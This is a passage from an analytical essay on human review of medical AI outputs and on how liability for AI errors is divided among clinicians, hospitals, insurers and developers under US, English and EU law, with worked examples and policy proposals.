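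The critics have good reasons to say that reviewers lack knowledge and control, but this varies across medicine. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Reviewers will range from those who meet all four to those who meet none.

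Price adds that people disagree about the reviewer's purpose. Designers may want better accuracy across all patients, while each patient wants the doctor to put them first. Some patients want a human involved as a matter of dignity, and doctors may want to stay in charge to protect their jobs and prestige. A reviewer cannot serve all these goals well, particularly if nobody has said which comes first. Price's later paper, *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), concludes that a growing body of research shows clinicians to be "poorly prepared to carry this burden".

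A viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues in *The Lancet* goes further, arguing that review works mainly as symbolic reassurance, as Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises it. They add that even a careful clinician who sees one case at a time cannot easily notice that a system performs worse for a particular group of patients. Experiments with deliberately wrong outputs test how often clinicians catch errors in individual cases.

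The claim that blame moves to the clinician is less secure than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. Few courts have considered negligence claims over medical AI, so lawyers are mostly predicting how courts would rule. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an expert statement about English law, discusses a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong. The defence would argue that the clinician was not negligent, and if the court agreed, the claim would fail. The patient would then have to pursue the developer or supplier, a route that Lawton and colleagues consider difficult. In that case, neither the clinician nor anyone else has absorbed the blame, and the patient may go without compensation.

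The claim that developers and hospitals respond by neglecting safety has the least evidence. The prediction is economically reasonable, but none of these writers measured whether developers build worse products when their customers carry the liability. Developers also have other reasons to care about errors. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley points out that the company behind COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, faced lawsuits and serious damage to its reputation over allegations of racial bias, even though the software was only meant to assist decision-makers.

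The complaint about unfairness does not depend on this prediction, because a doctor can be blamed unjustly even if the developer is working hard on the next version. The critics need the prediction to support their stronger conclusion that review makes care less safe.

### Accepting and rejecting can both expose the doctor

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in The BMJ, begins with an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. The doctor judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and justifying the decision not to take a biopsy. If the doctor overrides the AI and it was right, the patient's cancer treatment is delayed and the doctor may be liable.

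Suppose that, out of 100 nodules that look harmless to the doctor but suspicious to the AI, three are cancerous. A doctor who overrides the AI every time spares 97 people a needless biopsy, but could face three claims for missed cancer, each with a record that the AI flagged the nodule. A doctor who orders all 100 biopsies will probably hear few complaints, so doctors have a personal reason not to override the AI, even if overriding it is better for patients as a group.

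Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims and complaints, describes the same bind in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a paper calling for legal reform. The organisation says that a doctor who rejects an appropriate output may face an allegation of negligence if the patient does badly, and that one who follows an inappropriate output becomes the obvious target for a claim. A month later, the Royal Australasian College of Physicians gave a similar warning about Australian law in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026).

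Medical Protection offers two hypothetical cases, and neither is as clear as it first appears. In one, a general practitioner (GP) follows an AI's recommendation to increase a 69-year-old woman's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A week later she is in hospital with a serious bleed. She had recently had diarrhoea and vomiting, which can strengthen warfarin's effect, but the case notes mention only her blood tests being entered into the software. A careful GP might have caught the error by using the kind of knowledge about the patient that is supposed to justify having a reviewer.

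In the other case, software finds nothing abnormal on a 64-year-old man's chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured by this, also reports no significant abnormality, and the man turns out to have lung cancer. Medical Protection believes the developer should share liability. That may be right, but the radiologist looked at the same image and missed something that should have prompted further tests. The radiologist could have faced a claim for that even if no AI had been used.

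GPs have always risked blame for a wrong decision, whether they followed a specialist's advice or ignored it. AI adds a written record of every disagreement, and doctors cannot question the AI as they would a colleague. Whether this makes overriding the AI riskier than following it depends on how courts and juries react, which researchers have begun to test with mock jurors.

Medical Protection exists to defend doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them. Its cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens. It acknowledges that claims can take years to emerge. It also notes in a press release that doctors in private practice, unlike those in the NHS, rely on their own insurance or indemnity.

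### Telling patients can also move responsibility

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that telling patients when AI has influenced their care could become another way to avoid accountability. A hospital could use a poorly tested system, tell patients about it, and later say that the patients had known the risks.

Hatherley argues that disclosure is often the wrong remedy. If a system performs badly outside the hospital where its developers trained it, the hospital using it should fix it, limit its role or stop using it. Asking the patient to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer, who could have reduced that risk. Telling the patient that an opaque output came from an AI also doesn't help the doctor explain it.

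He argues against the claim that doctors who don't disclose are doing something wrong, but his argument is less persuasive as a reason not to disclose. He gives no example of an institution escaping blame in this way, and silence also weakens accountability, because a patient who doesn't know software was involved has no reason to ask who tested it. Disclosure probably does little harm if the hospital cannot treat it as consent to a faulty system.

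### Insurers' denials and the 1.2-second review

The most striking reports of review in name only come from health insurance. US insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and a doctor they employ often has to sign the refusal. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that a system at the insurer Cigna let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. They denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said doctors could "click and submit" 50 denials in 10 seconds.

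Cigna disputes what these figures mean. Cigna (2023) says that the system, called PxDx, is simple software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It checks whether Cigna's published policies accept the diagnosis code on a claim for that procedure. Cigna says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has received them, so nobody goes without care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and either side can appeal. According to The Hospitalist, members sued in California, alleging that state rules entitle them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

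If Cigna's description is accurate, PxDx is a poor example of AI, but it still illustrates nominal review. Matching two codes may not need a doctor. The problem is presenting the result as a doctor's medical judgement when no doctor has looked at the case.

Pressure to work quickly can also affect the review of more complicated cases. An account republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who researched guidelines and read patients' records before denying care. She cleared fewer cases than many of her peers. Some colleagues kept pace, she said, by pasting in the denial a nurse had already drafted. Day had the knowledge and authority to disagree, but taking the time to use them put her at odds with her employer's expectations about speed.

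nH Predict, software from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer used these predictions to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors. They also allege that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. Even if accurate, that figure would not give the error rate for all denials, because very few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases.

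UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The contract claim depends partly on insurance documents stating that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

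### Whether a qualified reviewer cures the fault

States have responded mainly by requiring a qualified human to make or review denials. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Eight states continued the trend in 2026 by restricting insurers' use of AI.

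These laws improve on merely requiring a signature. A doctor who denies 50 claims with one click has plainly not considered each patient's medical history. California also lets regulators inspect the software. But many states already required medical directors to review patient files before the Cigna story broke, according to Becker's, and the requirement alone did not ensure that they did.

Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 100 hours. An insurer saves money by keeping reviews short, and saves more when patients do not appeal a wrong denial. Unless regulators check how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the software, better-qualified people may sign denials under these laws with just as little review.

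Patients direct most of their anger and lawsuits at the insurer, so its reviewing doctor is not much of a liability sink. Green's argument fits this case better, because the doctor's signature makes an automated process look like individual medical judgement.

### Whether a weak reviewer is better than none

Defenders of review can accept much of this argument and still prefer a weak reviewer to none. If software produces 10,000 outputs and 500 are wrong, a hurried clinician who catches only one error in five still spares 100 patients a mistake.

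But the clinician will also reject some correct outputs. If they reject 1% of the 9,500 correct ones, they introduce 95 errors, and the review reduces the total by just five. At 2%, they introduce 190, and patients would be better off without the review, assuming all errors are equally serious. So the defence holds only when reviewers are reasonably good at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

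Critics also worry that hospitals will accept less accurate software because a clinician reviews its output. In the same example, leaving aside the wrong rejections, the clinician reduces 500 errors to 400. If the hospital, without a clinician to rely on, would have insisted on software that made only 400 errors, the review has added no safety. Nobody knows how often this happens.

The other reply is that an injured patient needs someone they can realistically hold accountable. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, notes that an AI developer may be in another country or insolvent, and that patients have no say in which tools their doctors use. Elish also thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way. Patients seem to want a person involved too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international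 survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI, although the endoscopists worried about liability.

This is a strong reason to have a person who answers to the patient, but a weak reason to make the reviewing clinician answer alone. The hospital is just as easy to find, has more money and chose the software. Phillips suggests that whoever buys an AI tool for a hospital has duties to both the patient and the doctor, including to understand the tool and keep monitoring it. A patient harmed by a wrong output may want to know why the hospital bought the system and whether anyone tested it on people like them, and the doctor who accepted the output often won't be able to tell them.

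## The view that accountability should follow control and knowledge

People at the hospital and the developer can often answer questions about the software that the reviewing clinician can't. This suggests another view, that each party should be accountable for what it controlled and for the risks it knew about or should have known about. The clinician would be accountable for the review, the hospital for choosing the tool and giving staff time to check it, and the developer for how the software performs and what it tells customers about the software's limits.

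Supporters of this view agree that clinicians should be accountable for their own judgment, but they object to treating a signature as proof that the clinician controlled everything that led up to it. Their principle goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault. Without that exception, a hospital could escape blame by never testing its software.

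The law already divides responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and developers, but having a clinician review the AI's output can shift more responsibility to the clinician than their control and knowledge justify.

### What the law expects of clinicians

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to show that the clinician's care fell below the required standard and caused the injury. English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted their actions as proper. Since a 1997 ruling, judges can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. US states set their own tests, many of which are based on what reasonable doctors customarily do.

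Both approaches depend on what other doctors do, and that is changing quickly. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of US physicians said they used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, although the most common uses were summarising research and writing notes. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. A doctor could then be negligent for not using a tool that most colleagues relied on.

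For now, doctors hear more cautious advice. A training module described in the AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* suggests that it may be prudent to keep to the established standard of care and to use AI mainly to confirm, assist or explore. Following this advice probably protects the doctor in court. But a doctor who uses AI only to confirm existing plans will gain little from it when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong.

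Courts have not yet said how thoroughly a doctor should check an AI's output. Phillips points out that English judges consider guidance from professional bodies when they set the standard, so a medical college could influence what a "reasonable doctor" has to do before accepting an output.

Clinicians can also have legal duties that they lack the information to carry out. A US federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed the rule as first proposed. A doctor who sees one case at a time can't easily notice a pattern of discrimination, so the developer or the hospital would have to compare results across many patients and share the findings.

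### What hospitals answer for

Most doctors in NHS hospitals are employees, so vicarious liability covers them, but many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors. A US hospital may avoid paying for a contractor's mistake, though many states hold it liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital.

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In 1991 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals have a duty to maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee the care those doctors give and adopt adequate policies. A patient could argue that untested AI is unsafe equipment, or that a schedule allowing thirty seconds per scan is an inadequate policy. Not every state recognises such claims, and courts have rarely had to apply them to AI.

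The Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why a hospital's choices matter. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. Hospitals used it as decision-support software without FDA clearance, so checking it was up to them. Before relying on the model, a hospital could have tested it on the records of 300 past sepsis patients and, at the same miss rate, would have found about 200 missed cases. A nurse could not have discovered this by reviewing outputs, because a missed case produces no alert to review.

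*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses this and three other documented failures to describe an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting the software, or nobody is consistently doing it. Such a vacuum can exist even where the law applies.

### Developers and the duty to warn

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that anyone was careless. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so a claim about medical software will usually concern its design or its warnings. In many US states, a patient who challenges a design must show that a safer alternative was feasible. For AI, that might be a version that rejects the types of scans it analyses poorly.

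US patients may face obstacles before they reach that question. Courts have often hesitated to treat standalone software as a product, although some have been willing to. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval blocks most state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that generally does not give their makers this protection.

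The learned-intermediary rule is another obstacle to claims about warnings. Most US states apply this rule to prescription drugs and many medical devices. Under it, the manufacturer can meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. The rule makes sense for a drug because the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks against the alternatives and can explain them in terms the patient understands.

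The rule fits AI less well. A hospital usually chooses the software, and the warnings may be in a manual that the radiologist has never opened. The rule protects manufacturers because the intermediary has knowledge and a real choice. If the clinician has neither, much of the reason for the rule disappears.

### How a clinician's review can protect the developer

Suppose a developer states in an AI's manual that the AI is less accurate on scans from older machines. If the court applies the learned-intermediary rule and considers this warning adequate, a claim that the developer should have warned the patient will probably fail. The developer may win even if the warning was poor, because the patient normally has to show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision. This is hard to show if the doctor testifies that they always make up their own mind.

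The developer can also argue that the output did no harm until a doctor acted on it, and that the doctor's judgment was the real cause of the injury. In law, a superseding cause is an event that breaks the link between an earlier fault and the harm. Ordinary carelessness by a doctor does not usually count as one, because a manufacturer can foresee it. The argument is stronger if the doctor ignored a clear warning or did something no developer could have expected.

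Those who want accountability to follow control have a good argument that doctors' haste should not excuse a developer that sold its software as a way to save time. A developer that promises faster reading can foresee that doctors will read faster and that some will miss things.

A patient can therefore sue both the doctor and the developer, but the claim against the doctor is usually easier to prove, as in England.

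### Contracts that move the cost again

Even if a court holds the developer liable, a contract can pass the cost to somebody else. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to reimburse another's losses. If a clinic agrees to indemnify a developer for claims arising from clinical use, and a court orders the developer to pay a patient $200,000, the developer can ask the clinic for the money. The patient has still won the case, but the clinic bears the cost unless it cannot afford to reimburse the developer.

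An opinion article by KevinMD (2026) warns that terms of service, which most clinicians click past, can put the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician. The terms may also list the checks, documentation and supervision that the vendor expects, and a patient's lawyer could use that list as evidence of what a careful user would have done.

Hospitals can ask vendors to indemnify them. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide, says that vendors may resist a broad indemnity, particularly when they use a client's data to improve models for other customers. The guide recommends that contracts expressly address claims of algorithmic bias. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a doctor in a small practice will usually have to accept the standard ones or go without the product.

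An indemnity also protects a customer only to the extent that the customer can prove the failure and the vendor can pay. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a firm that provides human backup for an AI and promises compensation if the backup fails. To cover the customer's losses on average, the promised compensation must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a failure costs the customer £100,000 but the customer can prove only half of all failures, the firm must promise at least £200,000 per proven failure.

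The firm must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. English courts may do so if the clause protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised keeping skilled human backup as such an interest. Insurers' exclusions for generative AI, which Bauer dates to January 2026, make such promises less credible because the firm may have to pay from its own funds. This is a theoretical model by the founder of a compliance firm, with assumed values for its main quantities, but it explains why an indemnity may protect less than its wording suggests.

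### The AMA's framework and policy

The AMA has made the most prominent recent case for changing liability rules. In an interview with TechNation, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, said that placing all the liability for an algorithm's output on the user "seems misguided". In his view, the developer, vendor, implementer or buyer is often better placed to control the risk, and in US health care the buyer often isn't the physician.

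The AMA set out this position in a framework on 29 October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. This fits the framework's division of responsibility by control, which would achieve little if a contract could shift the cost back to the doctor.

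*AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes a more detailed division of accountability. Developers would answer for their design choices, data, performance claims and disclosure of updates. Health systems would answer for purchasing, local testing, training and how the tool fits into the workflow. Clinicians would answer for using the tool appropriately, checking outputs in proportion to the risk and recording when they rely on or override them.

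On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates went further, adopting a policy to seek legislation under which doctors would not be liable for leaving an AI tool unused or rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable "rather than the physician". Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the AMA wants both federal and state legislation. Вести.ru's *в США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, a Russian summary of that reporting, adds that institutions would be liable if they require staff to use AI.

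Three days later, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. According to the announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (reposted by cfelixcpa, 2026), the proceedings cover priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The FSMB's involvement matters because a licensing board could still discipline a doctor even if a law made developers responsible for paying compensation.

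### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone furthest towards making developers liable. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including AI supplied online without hardware. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so claims over older systems will still fall under the previous rules.

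The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Bauer notes another presumption for cases in which technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient must still show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the developer can present evidence against the presumption.

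If a software defect and a doctor's mistake together cause an injury, the patient can recover the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law. Developers also cannot exclude their liability to the patient by contract. A clinician's review therefore does little to protect the developer from liability if the software was defective.

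A system that misses 5% of bleeds is not necessarily defective, since radiologists miss some too and the legal test is whether the system provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. A developer can also escape liability by showing that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has ruled out that defence.

The directive does not cover a hospital's decision to buy unsuitable software or a doctor's failure to look at a scan. Patients must bring those claims under national law and usually have to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped patients obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor. The withdrawal may matter less when a clinician reviews the AI's output than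 when the AI acts autonomously, because the proposal did not cover AI that only advised a human.

### The gap in English law

England still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed long before hospitals bought software by subscription. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered whether the Act covers AI. According to Phillips, the taskforce's consultative statement says that the Act covers AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally does not cover AI supplied on its own.

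An ECG machine with built-in AI could therefore count as a product, while the same AI running on the hospital's computers might not, even if the patient's injury and the developer's control were identical. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this area.

Where the Act does not apply, patients must rely on negligence. The taskforce sees an advantage in this, because a court can examine what everyone in the supply chain did. A judge could find the hospital at fault for deploying AI irresponsibly and the developer at fault for inaccurate claims about the AI's performance. This is close to assigning accountability by control and knowledge, but it requires the patient to prove what each party did wrong. The result is also hard to predict because there have been so few cases on medical AI.

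Uncertainty about liability is common. The Becker's Hospital Review article cites a 2025 World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for AI errors.

### Making the hospital pay for everything

Enterprise liability would avoid much of this dispute by making one organisation liable for all negligent care it provides, whoever made the mistake. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed a version for American hospitals in 1994. The Clinton administration considered a similar idea in 1993 but retreated after opposition from doctors and insurers. US veterans' hospitals already come close to it, because their patients have to sue the federal government instead of the doctor.

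The argument for holding the hospital accountable is stronger when AI is involved. A hospital can test software on its own patients, notice a pattern of errors across thousands of cases and give its radiologists more time. It can also bargain with the developer, which an injured patient cannot do. If the hospital pays for every negligent error, it has a financial reason to do all this.

But enterprise liability can make a hospital pay for someone else's mistake. If the developer hid a serious fault, the hospital had little control over it and should be able to recover the money from the developer. A small clinic may be no better at evaluating AI than the doctors who work there. And if patients still have to prove negligence, they would get no compensation for an error that occurred despite everyone's reasonable care.

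### One missed bleed under different rules

Imagine AI software marks a head scan as clear when the patient has a bleed. According to the manual, the software is less accurate on scans from older machines, but it analyses those scans instead of rejecting them. The hospital uses an older machine and never tested the software on its own scans. It allows the radiologist thirty seconds to review the scan, and the radiologist agrees with the AI and sends the patient home. A careful reader would have seen the bleed. The patient is permanently disabled, with losses of 1 million in the local currency.

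In the US case, a hypothetical jury assigns 40% of the fault to the radiologist, 40% to the hospital and 20% to the developer for a design that accepted unsuitable scans. The state makes each party pay only its own share.

| Rules | Who pays the patient | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| English law, NHS hospital | The hospital pays 1 million | The hospital, unless it can recover some from the developer |
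| US state law, as above | The radiologist (or an insurer) pays 400,000, the hospital 400,000 and the developer 200,000 | The hospital's cost rises to 600,000 if it agreed to indemnify the developer |
| The new EU directive, if the software is defective | The developer pays 1 million | The developer, less any contribution from the hospital or radiologist |
| The AMA's November policy, if the software is defective | The vendor, manufacturer or distributor pays, and the radiologist does not | The company that paid, unless a contract passes the cost on |
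| Enterprise liability | The hospital pays 1 million | The hospital, less anything it recovers from the developer |

If responsibility followed control and knowledge, the hospital would bear most of it. The hospital knew which machine it had and could have tested the software, and it decided how much time the radiologist would get. The developer is responsible for letting the software analyse scans it handled badly. The radiologist looked at the image and missed a visible bleed, but had little time to find it. None of the rules in the table reliably divides responsibility this way, though the American jury could come close by assigning more of the fault to the hospital.

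Small changes to the facts can substantially change who is accountable. If no human reader could have seen the bleed, the radiologist was probably not negligent, and the English patient would have to prove that the hospital deployed the software negligently or that the developer was negligent. If the radiologist had ten minutes and spent nine of them on the phone, most people would blame the radiologist much more. If the developer knew about the problem and left it out of the manual, the hospital's failure to test would look less serious.

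### Whether anyone would clearly be answerable

One worry is that the radiologist, the hospital and the developer would blame one another while the patient waits. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about government decisions involving so many officials that it is hard to say who is responsible. Cognizant describes the same problem in clinical AI, where the output can depend on the data, the hospital's configuration and the clinician's interpretation.

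One reply is that more than one person can bear full moral responsibility for the same harm. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is fully to blame. Compensation is different, because the patient should recover the 1 million only once. The law can handle this through joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect the full amount from any party at fault and leaves the parties to divide the cost. In the American example, if the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient would receive 1 million under this rule instead of 800,000. The drawback is that a hospital with 5% of the fault could have to pay everything, which is one reason many US states have restricted the rule.

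Accountability is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over their behaviour to deserve blame for it. If accountability strictly follows control and knowledge, that gap seems to remain. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven responded in 2018 that designers should make it possible to trace a system's behaviour to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Under that requirement, a hospital should not use a system if it cannot name such a person.

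Patients can also be compensated without anyone being found at fault, as New Zealand does for many treatment injuries. The philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished blame for past harm from a shared responsibility to change the processes that produce it. A developer and a hospital could have a duty to prevent further missed bleeds even if neither was to blame for the first.

These replies work only if somebody can find out what happened. The Becker's Hospital Review article points out that courts cannot determine what caused the harm unless they can reconstruct which version of the model ran and what it produced. According to Cognizant, the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Under the new product directive, patients generally have three years to claim from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable.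 A hospital could therefore lawfully delete the logs long before the deadline, unless another law requires it to keep them.

### The AMA as an interested party

The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would reduce their liability. In comments on the White House's AI plan, it supported both apportioning liability appropriately and limiting "physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". These aims conflict when a physician's fair share of the liability is large.

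The November policy shows how. Suppose an AI correctly flags a bleed and a radiologist with plenty of time dismisses the alert without opening the scan. The radiologist had the information and the power to prevent the harm, so they would be responsible under this view. A law that protected every doctor who declined an AI's recommendation would excuse them. The rule on defective products could have a similar effect if it excused a doctor who had every chance to notice the defect and did nothing.

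A narrower law could meet the AMA's concern without going this far. It could provide that disagreeing with an AI is not in itself evidence of negligence, and leave courts to decide whether the doctor examined the patient and the scan with reasonable care. That would protect a careful doctor who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong, but not one who overrides it without looking at the patient or the scan.

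The AMA's interest does not make its argument about control wrong. Vendors have an interest too, and they write the contracts. Not all doctors in the debate want to move responsibility elsewhere. At an AMA panel reported by Medical Economics, one speaker said that physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and in the same answer called for mandatory transparency from developers. To take on that responsibility, doctors need to know what the tools can and can't do.

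## The view that some AI systems should act without case-by-case review

A doctor who knows what an AI system can do might conclude that it should handle some tasks without a clinician reviewing each case. Supporters of this view think the company behind the system should answer for its errors. Most have in mind narrow, repetitive tasks, such as checking photographs of the eye for one disease, where the system's accuracy can be measured in advance.

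Supporters of this view argue that if the system is more accurate than its reviewer, review can add errors as well as delay. If no clinician is available, requiring one means the patient goes without care. They also argue that without a reviewer, the maker can't claim that a doctor made the real decision.

### When review makes results worse

As the example of the hurried clinician showed, a reviewer who rejects too many correct outputs can cancel out the benefit of catching wrong ones. How many is too many depends on the software's accuracy. Suppose a share *e* of the system's outputs are wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the correct ones. If all errors are equally serious, review reduces the total only when

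c × e > r × (1 − e)

If a reviewer catches half of the wrong outputs and 5% of outputs are wrong, review helps as long as the reviewer rejects fewer than 2.6% of the correct ones. That limit falls to about 0.5% if 1% of outputs are wrong, and to about 0.05% if 0.1% are wrong. As the software improves, a review that once helped patients can therefore start to harm them, even if the reviewer is as good as before.

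But errors are rarely equally serious. Wrongly holding a prescription renewal may delay it by a day or two, while wrongly approving one could cause a bleed. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong hold, a reviewer of the system with 1% errors could hold about 5% of the correct renewals before the review did more harm than good. The argument from accuracy is strongest where delay is dangerous or the reviewer is poor at spotting errors.

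The argument from access requires only that the AI be better than no care, not that it be better than a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) includes an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without automated prescription renewals, they may run out of medicine.

### How malpractice law could come to require the machine

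*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that liability could push hospitals in the same direction. It first describes how quickly new technology has become part of the standard of care. American courts expected doctors to X-ray suspected fractures very soon after the machines became available. Automated defibrillators went from the first clinical reports to standard equipment for first responders in about a decade.

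Diagnostic software could spread even faster because it runs remotely and a clinic only has to send the data. Once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at some diagnosis, a patient whose doctor misdiagnosed them could argue that failing to use the system was negligent. A doctor who used the system but overrode its diagnosis would be taking what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk", because the doctor might turn out to be wrong.

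They expect hospitals to keep doctors as reviewers at first. But the software saves money only if fewer doctors handle more cases, so each check would become less thorough. Eventually the doctors would refuse to accept the liability, or hospitals and insurers would remove them from the process.

Froomkin and colleagues oppose this. They argue that if nearly all the diagnoses in medical records come from AI, later systems will be trained on the mistakes of earlier ones, and few doctors will have the skill to notice. They would define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, though they admit that this would be expensive and could put care out of some patients' reach. As a warning, they cite electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined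 that promise, but malpractice verdicts based on it continued.

The prediction depends on courts treating better average accuracy as enough to create a duty to rely on AI. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor has this duty only if institutions have endorsed the system and the doctor knows enough about it to make an informed judgment about the patient. On this view, a hospital could lawfully keep its doctors' judgment in the process even after the software became more accurate than they are on average.

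### Dividing the work between AI and doctor

When a doctor reviews an AI's output, both have usually done the same task and the doctor has to reconcile two answers. Some clinician-researchers would rather give them different tasks. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol described three ways to divide the work in radiology in 2025, citing experiments in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. The AI could go first, for example by assembling the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist could read first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or each could take whole cases, with the AI reporting the clearly normal scans and the radiologist reading the rest. Only this third arrangement takes the doctor out of some decisions entirely.

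Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, went further in a 2026 JAMA essay. He argued that AI alone would probably outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. These tasks make up a large part of general practice.

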